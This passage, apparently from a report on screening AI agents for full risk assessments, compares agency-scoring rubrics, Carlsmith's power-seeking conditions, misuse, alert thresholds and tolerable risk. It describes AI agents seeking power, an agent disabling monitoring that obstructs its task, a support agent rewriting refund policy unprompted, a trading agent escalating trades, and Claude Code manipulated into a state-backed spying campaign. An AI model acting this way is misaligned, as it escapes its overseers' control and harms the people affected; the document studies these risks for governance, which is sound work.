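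*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test that grades a system from 0 to 4 on five properties and averages the grades. The properties are purpose, foresight, volition (starting actions beyond what the prompt requests), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan despite interruptions) and coherence. The average determines a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. These thresholds are provisional. At higher levels, an organisation might increase supervision, restrict tools or evaluate the system more often.

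Chiappetta and Mahari illustrate the test with a hypothetical assistant that drafts commercial contracts, which they score at about 3.0, or level 3. If an assessor lowered one of its five grades by one step, the average would fall to 2.8 and the assistant would drop to level 2. The formula also puts a system with a 0 for purpose and a 4 for everything else at level 3, with an average of 3.2, even though Dung would not consider a system with no goal an agent.

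Chiappetta and Mahari's most useful advice depends on the separate grades. If a system is persistent and starts its own actions but has limited foresight, they suggest limiting how long it can run and which tools it can use without being asked. If it has strong foresight and coherence, they suggest more monitoring and safeguards against strategic manipulation. Two systems at the same level could need different treatment, so a screener should give the assessors the five grades as well as the level.

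Presgraves also averages grades in his Autonomous Agency Scale, but he averages working and idle periods separately. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gets 2.29 while working and 0.57 while idle. ChatGPT gets 1.57 and 0.86, so it ranks below Claude Code while working but above it while idle. Even the separate averages hide large differences between individual grades. Claude Code gets a 4 for acting on its environment while working, which matters more to a screener than its 1 for social behaviour.

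In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) place an agent in the high-risk tier if it gets the highest grade on any one of twelve dimensions, however low its other grades are. Each dimension is graded from 1 to 3, and most concern the agent's place in an organisation, such as how many systems it reaches, how sensitive its data are and whether people can undo its actions. An agent also enters the high-risk tier if it is at the highest of the five autonomy levels from Feng and colleagues. A separate checklist of six properties, including having a goal and being able to act on the environment, determines how agentic the system is. The result is recorded but does not affect the tier.

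One of their illustrative profiles, a decision support system that only advises people, has an average of 1.42. It gets a 3 for data sensitivity because some systems of this type use medical or financial records, so it belongs in the high-risk tier. As Liu and colleagues define the tiers, the average that ARC calculates, supposedly to separate medium from low risk, can never change the result. Any grade of 2 is enough for medium risk, and an agent with only 1s has an average of 1.

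This rule catches isolated dangers but selects a large share of agents. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues profile, four are in the high tier, three in the medium tier and none in the low tier. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is in the medium tier, although their table of coding assistants gives its expected tier as low. They acknowledge that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and mention a voice technology that Britain's National Health Service introduced despite the technology's high-risk features. They reply that finding such features early lets developers build in protections. That defence is reasonable when the result is a set of controls, but weaker when every positive result leads to an expensive full assessment.

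Grading errors add to the number of agents that trigger a full assessment. If assessors have a 5% chance of wrongly giving a harmless agent a 3 on any one dimension, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false 3 across twelve dimensions is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. A grade that is too low can be just as serious. The illustrative transaction agent gets a 1 for action authority, which the rubric defines as "read-only or advisory", although Liu and colleagues describe such agents as executing purchases and payments. The rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and a 3 would move the agent from the medium tier to the high one. A company that used ARC for its trading agent would need to check this grade with particular care.

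*Capabilities*, from Singapore's government technology agency (GovTech), lists 15 capabilities but gives no scores to combine. It groups them into cognitive capabilities, such as planning and delegating to other agents; interaction capabilities, such as internet access and business transactions; and operational capabilities, such as running code and managing files. Some entries combine an ability with a permission. "Official communication", for example, means publishing statements for an organisation without human approval. A company could use the list to look for risky pairs, such as file management and internet access.

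| Rubric | What assessors grade | How the grades combine |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-Risk Index (Wang and colleagues) | 12 criteria, 0 to 3 | One average, four tiers |
| Functional Intentionality Test (Chiappetta and Mahari) | 5 dimensions, 0 to 4 | One average, five levels |
| Autonomous Agency Scale (Presgraves) | 7 dimensions, 0 to 5, working and idle | Two separate averages, no tiers |
| ARC (Liu and colleagues) | 12 dimensions, 1 to 3 | Highest grade and autonomy level, three tiers |
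| Capability list (GovTech) | 15 capabilities, no grades | No rule |

None of these works reports checking whether agents with higher results went on to cause more harm. Wang and colleagues tested their whole monitoring system on 1,033 scenarios generated by a language model. According to a separate copy of the same model, used as the judge, the system detected 99.81% of the violations and blocked about 58% of the attempts. But the test did not examine whether the index puts the right agents in the higher tiers. Liu and colleagues present illustrative scores rather than assessments of real systems, and Chiappetta and Mahari call their test "not a validated benchmark".

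Validating a rule would require grades from before deployment and incident records from afterwards. Serious incidents are rare, however. If 2% of agents caused one within a year, a study of 200 agents would have about four incidents, too few to tell whether a rule predicted them or matched them by chance. Researchers could get more data by also counting near misses, such as blocked attempts to use a forbidden tool.

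### The case for requiring several abilities together

Without outcome data, the best guide to a combination is an argument about why each part is necessary. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) provides one in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. He is concerned with AI systems that gain power over people in ways nobody intended, and he describes the systems that could do so by three properties:

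- *Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion or political strategy.
- *Agentic planning* means making and executing plans towards objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
- *Strategic awareness* means that those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

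The danger he describes largely disappears if any one property is missing. A brilliant research system that doesn't plan answers the question and stops. A planner without strategic awareness may organise a company's deliveries for years without considering that control of the company's servers would make the job easier. A system that plans and understands power but has modest abilities may try to gain some and fail. High grades on two properties don't make up for the lack of the third, so a sum is the wrong form of rule for this danger. The right form is a minimum profile:

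capability ≥ c and planning ≥ p and strategic awareness ≥ s

Meeting all three conditions does not make a catastrophe certain. Carlsmith's argument has further steps, including that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems and will find it hard to build ones that don't seek power. The screen can leave those steps to the full assessment. But his capability condition is too demanding for a screen, because a company would want to start its assessment well before an agent outperformed the best humans.

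Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions are not enough to apply this rule. Goal complexity covers part of planning, but no dimension covers strategic awareness. A company could add a dimension for strategic awareness and test it with questions about the agent's own situation, such as which accounts control its permissions and what would happen if someone revoked them. The answers would show only whether the agent has this knowledge, so testers would also have to check whether it uses the knowledge when it plans.

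Dung offers his five dimensions partly to explain when AI systems might seek power. Judging by his definitions, a system must be goal-directed and able to plan to do so. Without goal-directedness, it would have no use for power, and without planning, it would not come to value money or access as a step towards something else. Intentionality seems unnecessary, since a system could learn that access is useful without reflecting on its reasons.

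An agent can have large effects even with low efficacy, the ability to affect the world directly. Dung notes that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have high grades on every dimension except efficacy. They can still achieve a great deal through others. Similarly, a chatbot that plans well and persuades its users could have large effects without any tools of its own. Under the rule "every grade at least 3", this chatbot would not get a full assessment because of its one low grade. It would get one under a minimum profile for persuasion, which would set no minimum for efficacy.

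Each additional requirement is another opportunity to miss a dangerous agent. If assessors have a 5% chance of grading a dangerous agent too low on each of Carlsmith's three properties, and the errors are independent, they will miss 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of such agents. Carlsmith warns that muddled abstractions in this area are one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead. A developer who wants to avoid an assessment can also dispute a vague requirement. The company can reduce both problems by treating an unknown grade as meeting the requirement until someone has tested it, and by using the upper end of any range the assessors record.

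### A recommender system with little agency

Some harmful systems would fail nearly every joint requirement. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook considers a recommender system trained to maximise the time people spend watching videos on a platform such as YouTube. The system chooses which video to show next. Crook roughly assesses it on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Crook's assessment |
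|---|---|
| Goal-directedness, structural coherence | High |
| Learning | Fairly high |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high |
| Autonomy, temporal coherence | Low to moderate |
| Reflexivity, embodiment | Very low |

Structural coherence means that the system's parts work well together, and reflexivity means that it can reflect on its own goals. The recommender acts only when a user opens the platform, has no body and never examines its goals. It has nothing like Carlsmith's strategic awareness. Yet Crook argues that such systems plausibly contribute to digital addiction, in which people repeatedly watch longer than they want to. He cites a study that linked recommender systems to excessive use of video websites.

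Crook's explanation is a problem for all four rules because none of them allows a lower grade to make an agent more worrying. People recognise an agent mainly by its body, self-started movement, visible pursuit of a goal and persistence over time. A runner who meets a growling dog sees all of these and changes course. The recommender has few of these signs, so its users are not on their guard, but it has the goal-directedness, flexibility and learning that make an agent hard to resist. If Crook is right, its low grades contribute to the harm in combination with these capabilities.

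Crook sets out four conditions under which an agent's profile can help explain a harm: people suffer by acting against their own considered goals, the system behaves as if it benefits from this, its abilities as an agent contribute to the harm, and people's failure to recognise it as an agent also contributes. He considers the fourth condition the most contentious. To support it, he cites studies in which people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, but he calls this evidence only suggestive.

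Screeners don't need to settle the fourth condition, because the other three are enough for concern. They can add to the list a profile with high grades for goal-directedness and learning, many users, and a measure of success that can rise while users become worse off. This profile would set no minimum grade for autonomy or planning. The example therefore counts against using Carlsmith's conditions as the only trigger, but screeners can still use them for the danger they describe.

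### Whether misuse needs its own screen

A narrow tool can be dangerous with even less agency than a recommender. Consider a program that finds a flaw in a piece of software and returns working attack code. It does one task on request, and a person has to use the result. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's levels, it might get 1 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Its total of 6 is below AlphaGo's 7, although the program would be far more useful to a criminal. AlphaGo's grades are equal or higher on every dimension except efficacy, so the only sensible cut-off that would select the program but not AlphaGo is an efficacy grade of 2. That cut-off would also select ChatGPT-3.5 and most other chatbots.

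Defenders of agency profiles can reply that misuse is a separate question and needs a separate screen. When a person supplies the goal and the plan, the screener has to find out how much the tool adds to what that person could already do. Crook makes a similar distinction by excluding harms that simpler systems cause through malfunction or misuse. Developers already use their frameworks to test for dangerous skills in systems with little autonomy. A separate screen also keeps the agency profile from becoming a list of every skill that could hurt someone.

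The reply is sound for the attack-code program but not for every case of misuse. Liu and colleagues cite an incident that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code into spying on roughly 30 targets. The agent carried out around 80–90% of the attack autonomously. This was misuse because people chose the purpose, but the agent's autonomy greatly reduced the human effort required. Two separate screens could both clear an agent like this if its hacking skill and its autonomy were each just under their respective cut-offs.

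The company can avoid this gap by keeping one list of minimum profiles that covers specialised skills and permissions as well as grades of agency. An agent that meets any profile on the list gets a full assessment. The sample below uses the invented grades for the company's three agents and assumes that quick tests showed the coding agent can break into a weakly defended server but not a well-defended one.

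| Scenario | Minimum grades | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal obtains attacks on well-defended servers | None | Finds new flaws and writes working attacks | No match |
| Criminals attack hundreds of weakly defended hospitals | Planning 3, flexibility 3, autonomy 4 | Can break into weakly defended servers | The coding agent lacks only autonomy |
| The agent disables monitoring that obstructs its task | Planning 3, flexibility 3, goal representation 3 | Can change the monitoring software | The coding agent lacks only access |
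| The agent makes ruinous trades after a false news report | Autonomy 4 | Can place large orders without approval | The trading agent matches |

In the two criminal scenarios, skill and autonomy can substitute for each other. An agent that works for days without help is worrying at a lower level of hacking skill than one that only answers requests. On this list, the company would spend its money on assessing the trading agent, provided that agent can place large orders alone. If the company limited the size of the agent's orders, no agent would match a scenario, and the money could go to open-ended testing or writing more scenarios.

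The company has to add scenarios to the list as it gains experience, and a scenario that nobody has written can't trigger an assessment. A long list also selects more agents, much like ARC's "any" rule. But assessors can see from the matching scenario which abilities to examine, which they can't learn from a total of 14.

### Changes that should reopen the question

If the screen finds that an agent doesn't need a full assessment, that result applies only to the agent as it was when screened. Liu and colleagues recommend classifying an agent again when its abilities, tools or place of use change, such as when it gets new integrations or access to new data. Even small companies change their agents often, so repeating the whole screen each time would be slow. A list of minimum profiles shortens the work because the company can record which agents are one requirement away from a match and watch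 for the change that would complete it.

For the coding agent, that change could be to a single setting. If a customer can switch off the agent's approval requests, its autonomy grade should already reflect this, and the agent matches the hospital scenario today. If only the company can switch them off, doing so should automatically trigger a full assessment. Giving the agent access to the monitoring software would also trigger one, because the agent would then match a different scenario.

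New tools can complete the combination of grades that triggers a full assessment, even when the model stays the same. Liu and colleagues describe four ways of deploying a coding assistant, from one that suggests code to one with access to live systems or the cloud, and they expect the tier to rise from low to high across the four. The risk a tool adds also depends on what the agent already has. Internet search adds little risk to an agent with no confidential files, but it gives an agent that reads personnel records a possible way to send them out.

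Memory can raise several grades at once. Dung points out that a chatbot that can't carry knowledge between conversations is severely limited in long-term planning. Lasting memory removes that limit, so the old planning grade no longer applies. In ARC, an assistant that retrieves internal documents is medium risk, but the same type of assistant moves to the high tier if it remembers users between sessions and handles regulated data.

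*Wider access* can mean that the agent reaches more systems or that more people can use it. Opening an internal tool to the public changes none of its grades, but it gives criminals a chance to try it. The screener should therefore check the misuse scenarios again even if the software hasn't changed.

*Connections between agents* need a different check. ARC gives a group the highest tier of any member. This would miss cases where one agent plans well but has no access, and another has access but follows simple instructions. Neither matches the monitoring scenario alone, but together they might. The company should also draw up a profile for the group, using any member's highest grade on each dimension and every permission that any member holds. The group profile will sometimes overstate the danger, because the agents may cooperate badly. A quick test of the whole group can show whether they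 do.

An agent's behaviour can change without any decision by the company. Wang and colleagues give the example of a customer support agent that starts to rewrite the refund policy during live chats. Their system recalculates the agent's index as 0.71, which puts it in the second-highest tier and leads to closer monitoring. The figure must be a rough illustration, since twelve whole-number scores divided by 36 can't produce 0.71, but recalculating after unexpected behaviour is sensible. They also describe a trading agent cleared for small retail trades that moves on to transactions worth millions without exceeding its original permissions. A company that reconsidered the need for a full assessment only when it changed the agent's permissions would miss this shift.

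Small changes can also add up. An agent might gain a calendar in March, a longer memory in May and the right to send emails in July, and each update could look too minor for a new screening. The screener should compare the July profile with the one from the last screening, not the one from May.

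## Where to set the threshold for concern

A screener needs two numbers to decide whether an agent's abilities have grown enough to cause concern. The *danger level* is the level of a capability at which a specified serious harm becomes feasible. The *alert threshold* is a lower level at which the full risk assessment must begin. It is lower because the assessment takes weeks, and if the two levels were the same, the company would not start until the agent was already dangerous.

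### From a tolerable risk to a danger level

The word "feasible" needs a number, because even a weak agent might carry out an attack once in a million attempts. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, derive it from the amount of risk that people are willing to accept. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *CENTRY* (2026), a paper on estimating and monitoring AI risk, defines it as the average harm over a set period:

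risk = sum over possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome × harm it causes)

In Koessler and colleagues' method, a regulator or company first sets a limit on risk. It then maps how a capability could lead to harm, much as threat scenarios do. Finally, it sets the danger level at the capability where the estimated risk would exceed the limit.

Suppose the company will accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 a year that criminals use its coding agent to shut down hundreds of hospitals. Security experts put the chance that a criminal group gets hold of the agent and tries this at 1 in 500 a year. The company can then accept a success rate of at most 5% for such an attempt, since 1/500 × 5% = 1/10,000. The experts think that an agent with a time horizon of 10 hours would succeed 1% of the time, one with 40 hours 5% of the time, and one with 80 hours 15% of the time, so the danger level is 40 hours.

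These figures are invented, and experts would dispute any real ones. But they could now dispute a particular estimate, such as the 1 in 500, instead of arguing about whether 40 hours sounds alarming. The danger level also depends on how likely an attempt is. If the company sold the agent only to vetted customers, and this reduced the chance of an attempt to 1 in 2,000, it could tolerate a success rate of 20%, and the danger level would rise above 80 hours. Koessler and colleagues criticise developers for mostly asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and not how likely it is to do so.

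Older industries have set such limits for decades. In American aviation, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's risk of killing any given member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. By these standards, the company's limit for the hospital attack is very lenient.

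The company must also decide whether its limit covers each source of risk separately or all of them together. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch, then replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If the company had 20 agents that could each make the hospital attack possible, and wanted to keep the total at 1 in 10,000, each agent could contribute only 1 in 200,000. *CENTRY* proposes a similar "risk budget" for the components of an AI system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers usually judge each risk separately and often say nothing about the total.

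Researchers have since worked out the middle step in more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, mostly from historical rates and incident reports, and then the risk the models add. Experts review the estimates, and the researchers tested one cybersecurity expert by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him. Ziosi and colleagues also describe how Rodriguez and colleagues look for the bottlenecks in an attack and estimate how much AI reduces the attacker's costs there.

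Koessler and colleagues advise against applying risk estimates mechanically. Few AI disasters have happened, so the estimates depend on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their systems, and governments, which know more about attackers. They recommend that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on those thresholds, because capabilities are easier to test than risks.

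### When an assessment is worth its cost

A simple rule gives the probability of danger at which an assessment pays for itself. Let C be the cost of the assessment, L the loss if the agent is dangerous and nobody notices, and r the share of that loss that an assessment would avert. If the agent is dangerous with probability p, the assessment averts a loss of p × r × L on average. It is worth running when this exceeds C, which means when

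p > C ÷ (r × L)

If an assessment costs $2 million, including the cost of delay, and would avert half of a $1 billion loss (r = 0.5), the threshold is 2 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.4%. A screener who was 99% sure that an agent was harmless should therefore still order the assessment. The share averted, r, matters as much as the size of the loss. If managers usually ignored the assessors' findings, so that r was only 0.05, the threshold would be 4%.

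Ziosi and colleagues warn that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety decisions when uncertainty is great and harms are hard to price. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option across many plausible futures. The company could do a simple version of this with the cost rule. If the loss might be from $100 million to $10 billion, and r from 0.2 to 0.8, the threshold lies between 0.025% and 10%. Whichever values in these ranges are right, an agent with a 15% chance of being dangerous needs an assessment and one with a 0.01% chance does not. If an agent's chance falls between 0.025% and 10%, the company should try to narrow the estimates.

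The screener sees test results, not probabilities, so the company also needs to know how often its screen is wrong. Suppose it has 100 agents, of which 5 are dangerous, and the screen flags 90% of the dangerous agents and 20% of the harmless ones. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous and 19 harmless agents and misses 0.5 dangerous ones. About four in five full assessments are therefore of harmless agents. But an agent that passes still has a 0.5 ÷ 76.5 = 0.65% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 0.4% threshold, so the screen is too lenient by the cost rule.

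The company could lower the alert threshold to catch more dangerous agents, but it would also run more needless assessments. The total cost in the table is $2 million for each assessment plus $500 million for each dangerous agent missed. The $500 million is the part of the loss that an assessment would have averted.

| Alert threshold | Dangerous agents caught | Harmless agents flagged | Full assessments | Dangerous agents missed | Total cost |
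|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 5% | 8.25 | 1.5 | $767 million |
| Middle | 90% | 20% | 23.5 | 0.5 | $297 million |
| Low | 98% | 50% | 52.4 | 0.1 | $155 million |
| None (every agent assessed) | 100% | 100% | 100 | 0 | $200 million |

The low threshold costs the least, even though it means assessing half the harmless agents. Assessing every agent costs more because the extra assessments rarely find anything. A company that can pay for only a few assessments can't use the low threshold, but it can start with the agents for which p × r × L is highest and restrict the permissions of the others.

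### Room for growth and weak tests

Capabilities can rise between one screening and the next. If a capability doubles every T months and D months pass between screenings, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) in the gap, so the company should divide the danger level by that factor:

alert threshold = danger level ÷ 2^(D/T)

With a doubling time of 4 months and a gap of 6 months, the divisor is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. A danger level of 40 hours then gives an alert threshold of about 14 hours. An agent just below 14 hours today would reach 40 hours at about the time of the next screening. The alert threshold could be 24 hours if the company screened every three months, but would have to be 5 hours if it screened once a year.

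D should also include the time a full assessment takes. If assessors need six weeks, D rises to 7.5 months and the alert threshold falls to about 11 hours. If the company also needs time to put safeguards in place, the threshold falls further.

The formula assumes smooth growth, so an agent should still be screened again as soon as its underlying model changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly propose that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of these no longer holds.

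A second margin allows for weak elicitation, because quick tests rarely show an agent's best performance. The company could estimate this margin by running both quick and thorough tests on a few agents and comparing the results. If the thorough tests gave horizons 1.5 times as long, the company would divide the alert threshold by 1.5, lowering it from 14 hours to about 9. It should record each margin separately so that the tester, the screener and the manager don't each add their own allowance for the same weakness.

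Ziosi and colleagues explain that the European code requires a safety margin to cover capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. They find that developers often leave such margins out.

An alert threshold of 9 hours would flag almost any coding agent that made full use of a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Mythos Preview, because METR's estimates for both are already higher. The company shouldn't raise the threshold merely because many agents exceed it. It can instead apply the scenario's whole minimum profile, including the ability to work without approval.

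### Doubt and the burden of proof

A company can treat an agent as harmless until tests show that it is dangerous, or as dangerous until tests show that it is harmless. The choice makes a large difference when there are few tests. Suppose testers run the hospital attack in a simulation 20 times and the agent fails every time. The agent would pass under the first rule. But an agent that succeeded 5% of the time, the most the company can tolerate, would fail all 20 attempts in 36% of such tests. To reduce that figure below 5%, the testers would need 59 failures in a row. If the company's limit were 1 in a million a year instead of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 6,000 failures in a row.

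OpenAI restricted work on the model Astra in August 2026, after saying that it "cannot rule out" a Critical level in cybersecurity. If it had waited until that level was confirmed on 1 September, work on a model that turned out to be above the threshold would have continued under the old controls for more than three weeks. The case doesn't show how often such doubts are false alarms.

Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would require a full assessment of every agent, because no number of failed attempts reduces the probability of danger to zero. A company that adopts this standard therefore needs to say how small a probability it will ignore. In the cost example, the threshold is 0.4%. The standard is easiest to defend when deciding whether to start an assessment, since a false alarm costs only $2 million. Withdrawing a useful product costs much more, so the company might reasonably want stronger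 evidence first, unless the possible harm is catastrophic.

Anthropic's difficulty with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that the standard also stops being selective as capabilities rise. If a developer can no longer rule out danger for any new model, it doesn't need to screen its newest models and can assess them all on a schedule.

### How precisely developers state their thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that its members' safety frameworks set "clear thresholds" at which a company may pause deployment or development. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found much less clarity. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, including several criteria about thresholds. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at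 33% and a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

| What the framework should contain | Scores |
|---|---|
| A tolerable risk that combines probability and severity | No company above 10% |
| Measurable capability thresholds | 8 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Measurable standards for safeguards against misuse | No company above 10% |
| Fixed intervals for repeating tests | Anthropic 100%, Naver 90%, 7 of 12 at 10% or below |
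| Attention to outside changes, such as better-equipped attackers | 10 of 12 at 10% or below |
| Reasons to think the thresholds keep risk tolerable | No company above 50% |

Some companies say how much harm they consider severe but not what probability of it they would accept. xAI, for example, counts more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse as severe. Nobody can derive a danger level from these figures without a probability. Many capability thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement is more precise. It is met when AI produces one model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

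*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a useful standard: several evaluators with the same resources should agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold. They could probably agree on OpenAI's rule if they had the company's records, but they would struggle to agree on "meaningful uplift".

The growth margin depends on the interval between tests. Naver promised to test every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. If a sixfold increase in performance meant a time horizon six times as long, a danger level of 40 hours would require an alert threshold below 7 hours.

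The scores have limits. Stelling and colleagues graded what the documents promise, so a company with good private practices could score badly, and one with a precise but far too high threshold could score well. They measured young frameworks against industries with decades of experience. They work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies they scored. Anthropic has since replaced the policy they scored, including the testing intervals that earned it 100%.

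Even a precise threshold offers little protection if the company can remove it. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and its Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cybersecurity tests. xAI published the final framework in August without the thresholds.

### Marginal risk and shifting baselines

Tolerable risk can refer to the total risk or to the *marginal risk*, which is how much a system adds to existing risk. Criminals attacked hospitals before AI agents existed, so it would make little sense to attribute all such attacks to the coding agent. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they want it measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

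Choosing a baseline is harder. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several options, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. A competitor's current model is another option. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether their baseline includes AI systems already available.

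GovAI considers marginal risk sensible in general but points out clauses that let a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues scored both had such a clause. A reasonable argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already use an equally capable model elsewhere, strict limits on a second one inconvenience honest customers and protect few people.

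The argument is weaker when every company uses it. Suppose each new model is allowed to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one available. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) what it was, even though every release followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline would make the whole increase visible. OpenAI uses such a baseline, the tools of 2021, when it chooses which capabilities to track.

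*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to any use of marginal risk. It compares an AI developer to a laboratory whose poor security creates a 1% chance of a pandemic every month. If other laboratories were equally careless, the marginal risk from this one would look smaller, but few people would consider its security acceptable. One comment on the post argues that with only three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be no less than a tenth of the total. A reply supposes that there are three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, compared with 96% if there were only two developers, so each can truthfully claim to add only about 3 percentage points.

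The example is extreme, but it is a good reason to set a limit on total risk as well. The company can use marginal risk to judge whether withholding its coding agent would make hospitals safer, but marginal risk doesn't measure whether hospitals are safe enough. A regulator who considered only marginal risk could approve all three developers even if the total risk were too high.

Comparisons with competitors are also irrelevant to many of the company's own risks. If the coding agent holds the password to the customer database, a rival's equally capable agent doesn't make a leak less harmful, because the rival's agent has no access to that database. When a risk comes from an agent's permissions, the company should count all of it.

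### Training compute as a stand-in

Regulators wanted a threshold they could apply before anyone tested a model, so they chose the amount of computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A 2023 American executive order set a reporting threshold ten times higher.

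Compute is easy to measure, and developers can forecast it before training begins. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Capability tests cost more and come later. Koessler and colleagues therefore accept compute as a first filter to identify models for closer scrutiny, but not as a basis for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

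Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the link between compute and capability weakens as training methods improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that now takes 10²⁵ operations to train would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ in two years. The new model would be equally capable but fall well below the threshold. They conclude that compute should set "a floor, not a ceiling". A large training run can put a model in a stricter category, but a small one should not exempt it from further tests.

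Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems whose performance is at most a year behind the best. This definition leaves out compute and moves with the technology, so better training methods don't make it obsolete. But it can't serve as a danger level, because a model that can attack hospitals is still dangerous after newer models overtake it. Brundage and colleagues also argue that testing models in isolation is not enough, since risk arises from the combination of software, hardware and the way a company makes decisions.

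This criticism also applies to screening, because the 10²⁵ compute threshold can't distinguish between two agents built on the same model. Compute can help a regulator decide which developers to supervise, but the company needs each agent's capability profile and permissions to decide which of its own agents should get a full risk assessment.

### Who should choose the tolerable risk

The total costs in the screening example depend on whose losses are counted. Suppose the harm would cost society $1 billion but the company only $50 million in fines, compensation and lost customers. If the company counts only its own loss, the cost rule gives a threshold of 2 ÷ (0.5 × 50) = 8% instead of 0.4%. The high alert threshold then becomes the cheapest, at $54 million, compared with $107 million for the low one. The company could follow the cost rule honestly and still leave 1.5 dangerous agents unexamined,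 because hospitals and patients would bear most of the loss.

Koessler and colleagues think that regulators should ideally set the tolerable risk, mainly because regulators have better incentives and more legitimacy to decide what the public must bear. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation the regulator, not each airline or manufacturer, decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. In AI, as Bengio and colleagues observed in the 2025 edition of their report, the choice is often left to the companies. Almost none of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored mentions seeking outside guidance or the public's views on how much risk to tolerate.

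Regulators would have to weigh precaution against the cost of needless assessments. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm is more serious and harder to reverse. Dutch nuclear rules permit a likelihood of 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million a year for one that kills 100, so the permitted likelihood falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold. An AI regulator that took the same approach would set very low alert thresholds for agents that could harm many people at once.

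Needless assessments also harm people, though those people are harder to identify. In the screening example with the middle threshold, 19 harmless agents wait for an assessment. If each waits six weeks, customers lose a total of 114 weeks of use, and some of those agents might have repaired security flaws or helped doctors. Critics of the British rule that companies must reduce risk as far as is "reasonably practicable" complain that it is vague, encourages harmful caution and stifles innovation. The case for precaution is therefore strongest when an agent could do irreversible harm to people other than its owner. If an agent can only waste its owner's money, the owner can reasonably choose the threshold.

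Even with a public limit, the company could still influence the result. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk limits give companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are easy to defend when the evidence is poor. One remedy is to ask different experts to estimate each step of a scenario, so that none of them controls the final figure. Regulators can also check the estimates or make their own, but they need a great deal of expertise.

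Toh and Jain compare three ways to assign AI systems to categories of access, and the same choice arises for alert thresholds. Developers can act quickly, but nobody verifies their decisions. Regulators have authority but are slow and work with coarse rules. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, an independent body that certifies the assignment against published evaluations. For screening, the three could divide the tasks. A regulator would set the tolerable risk of harm to the public, and an independent body would translate that risk into danger levels. Each company would then set its own alert thresholds below those levels, based on how often it tests and how quickly its agents change.
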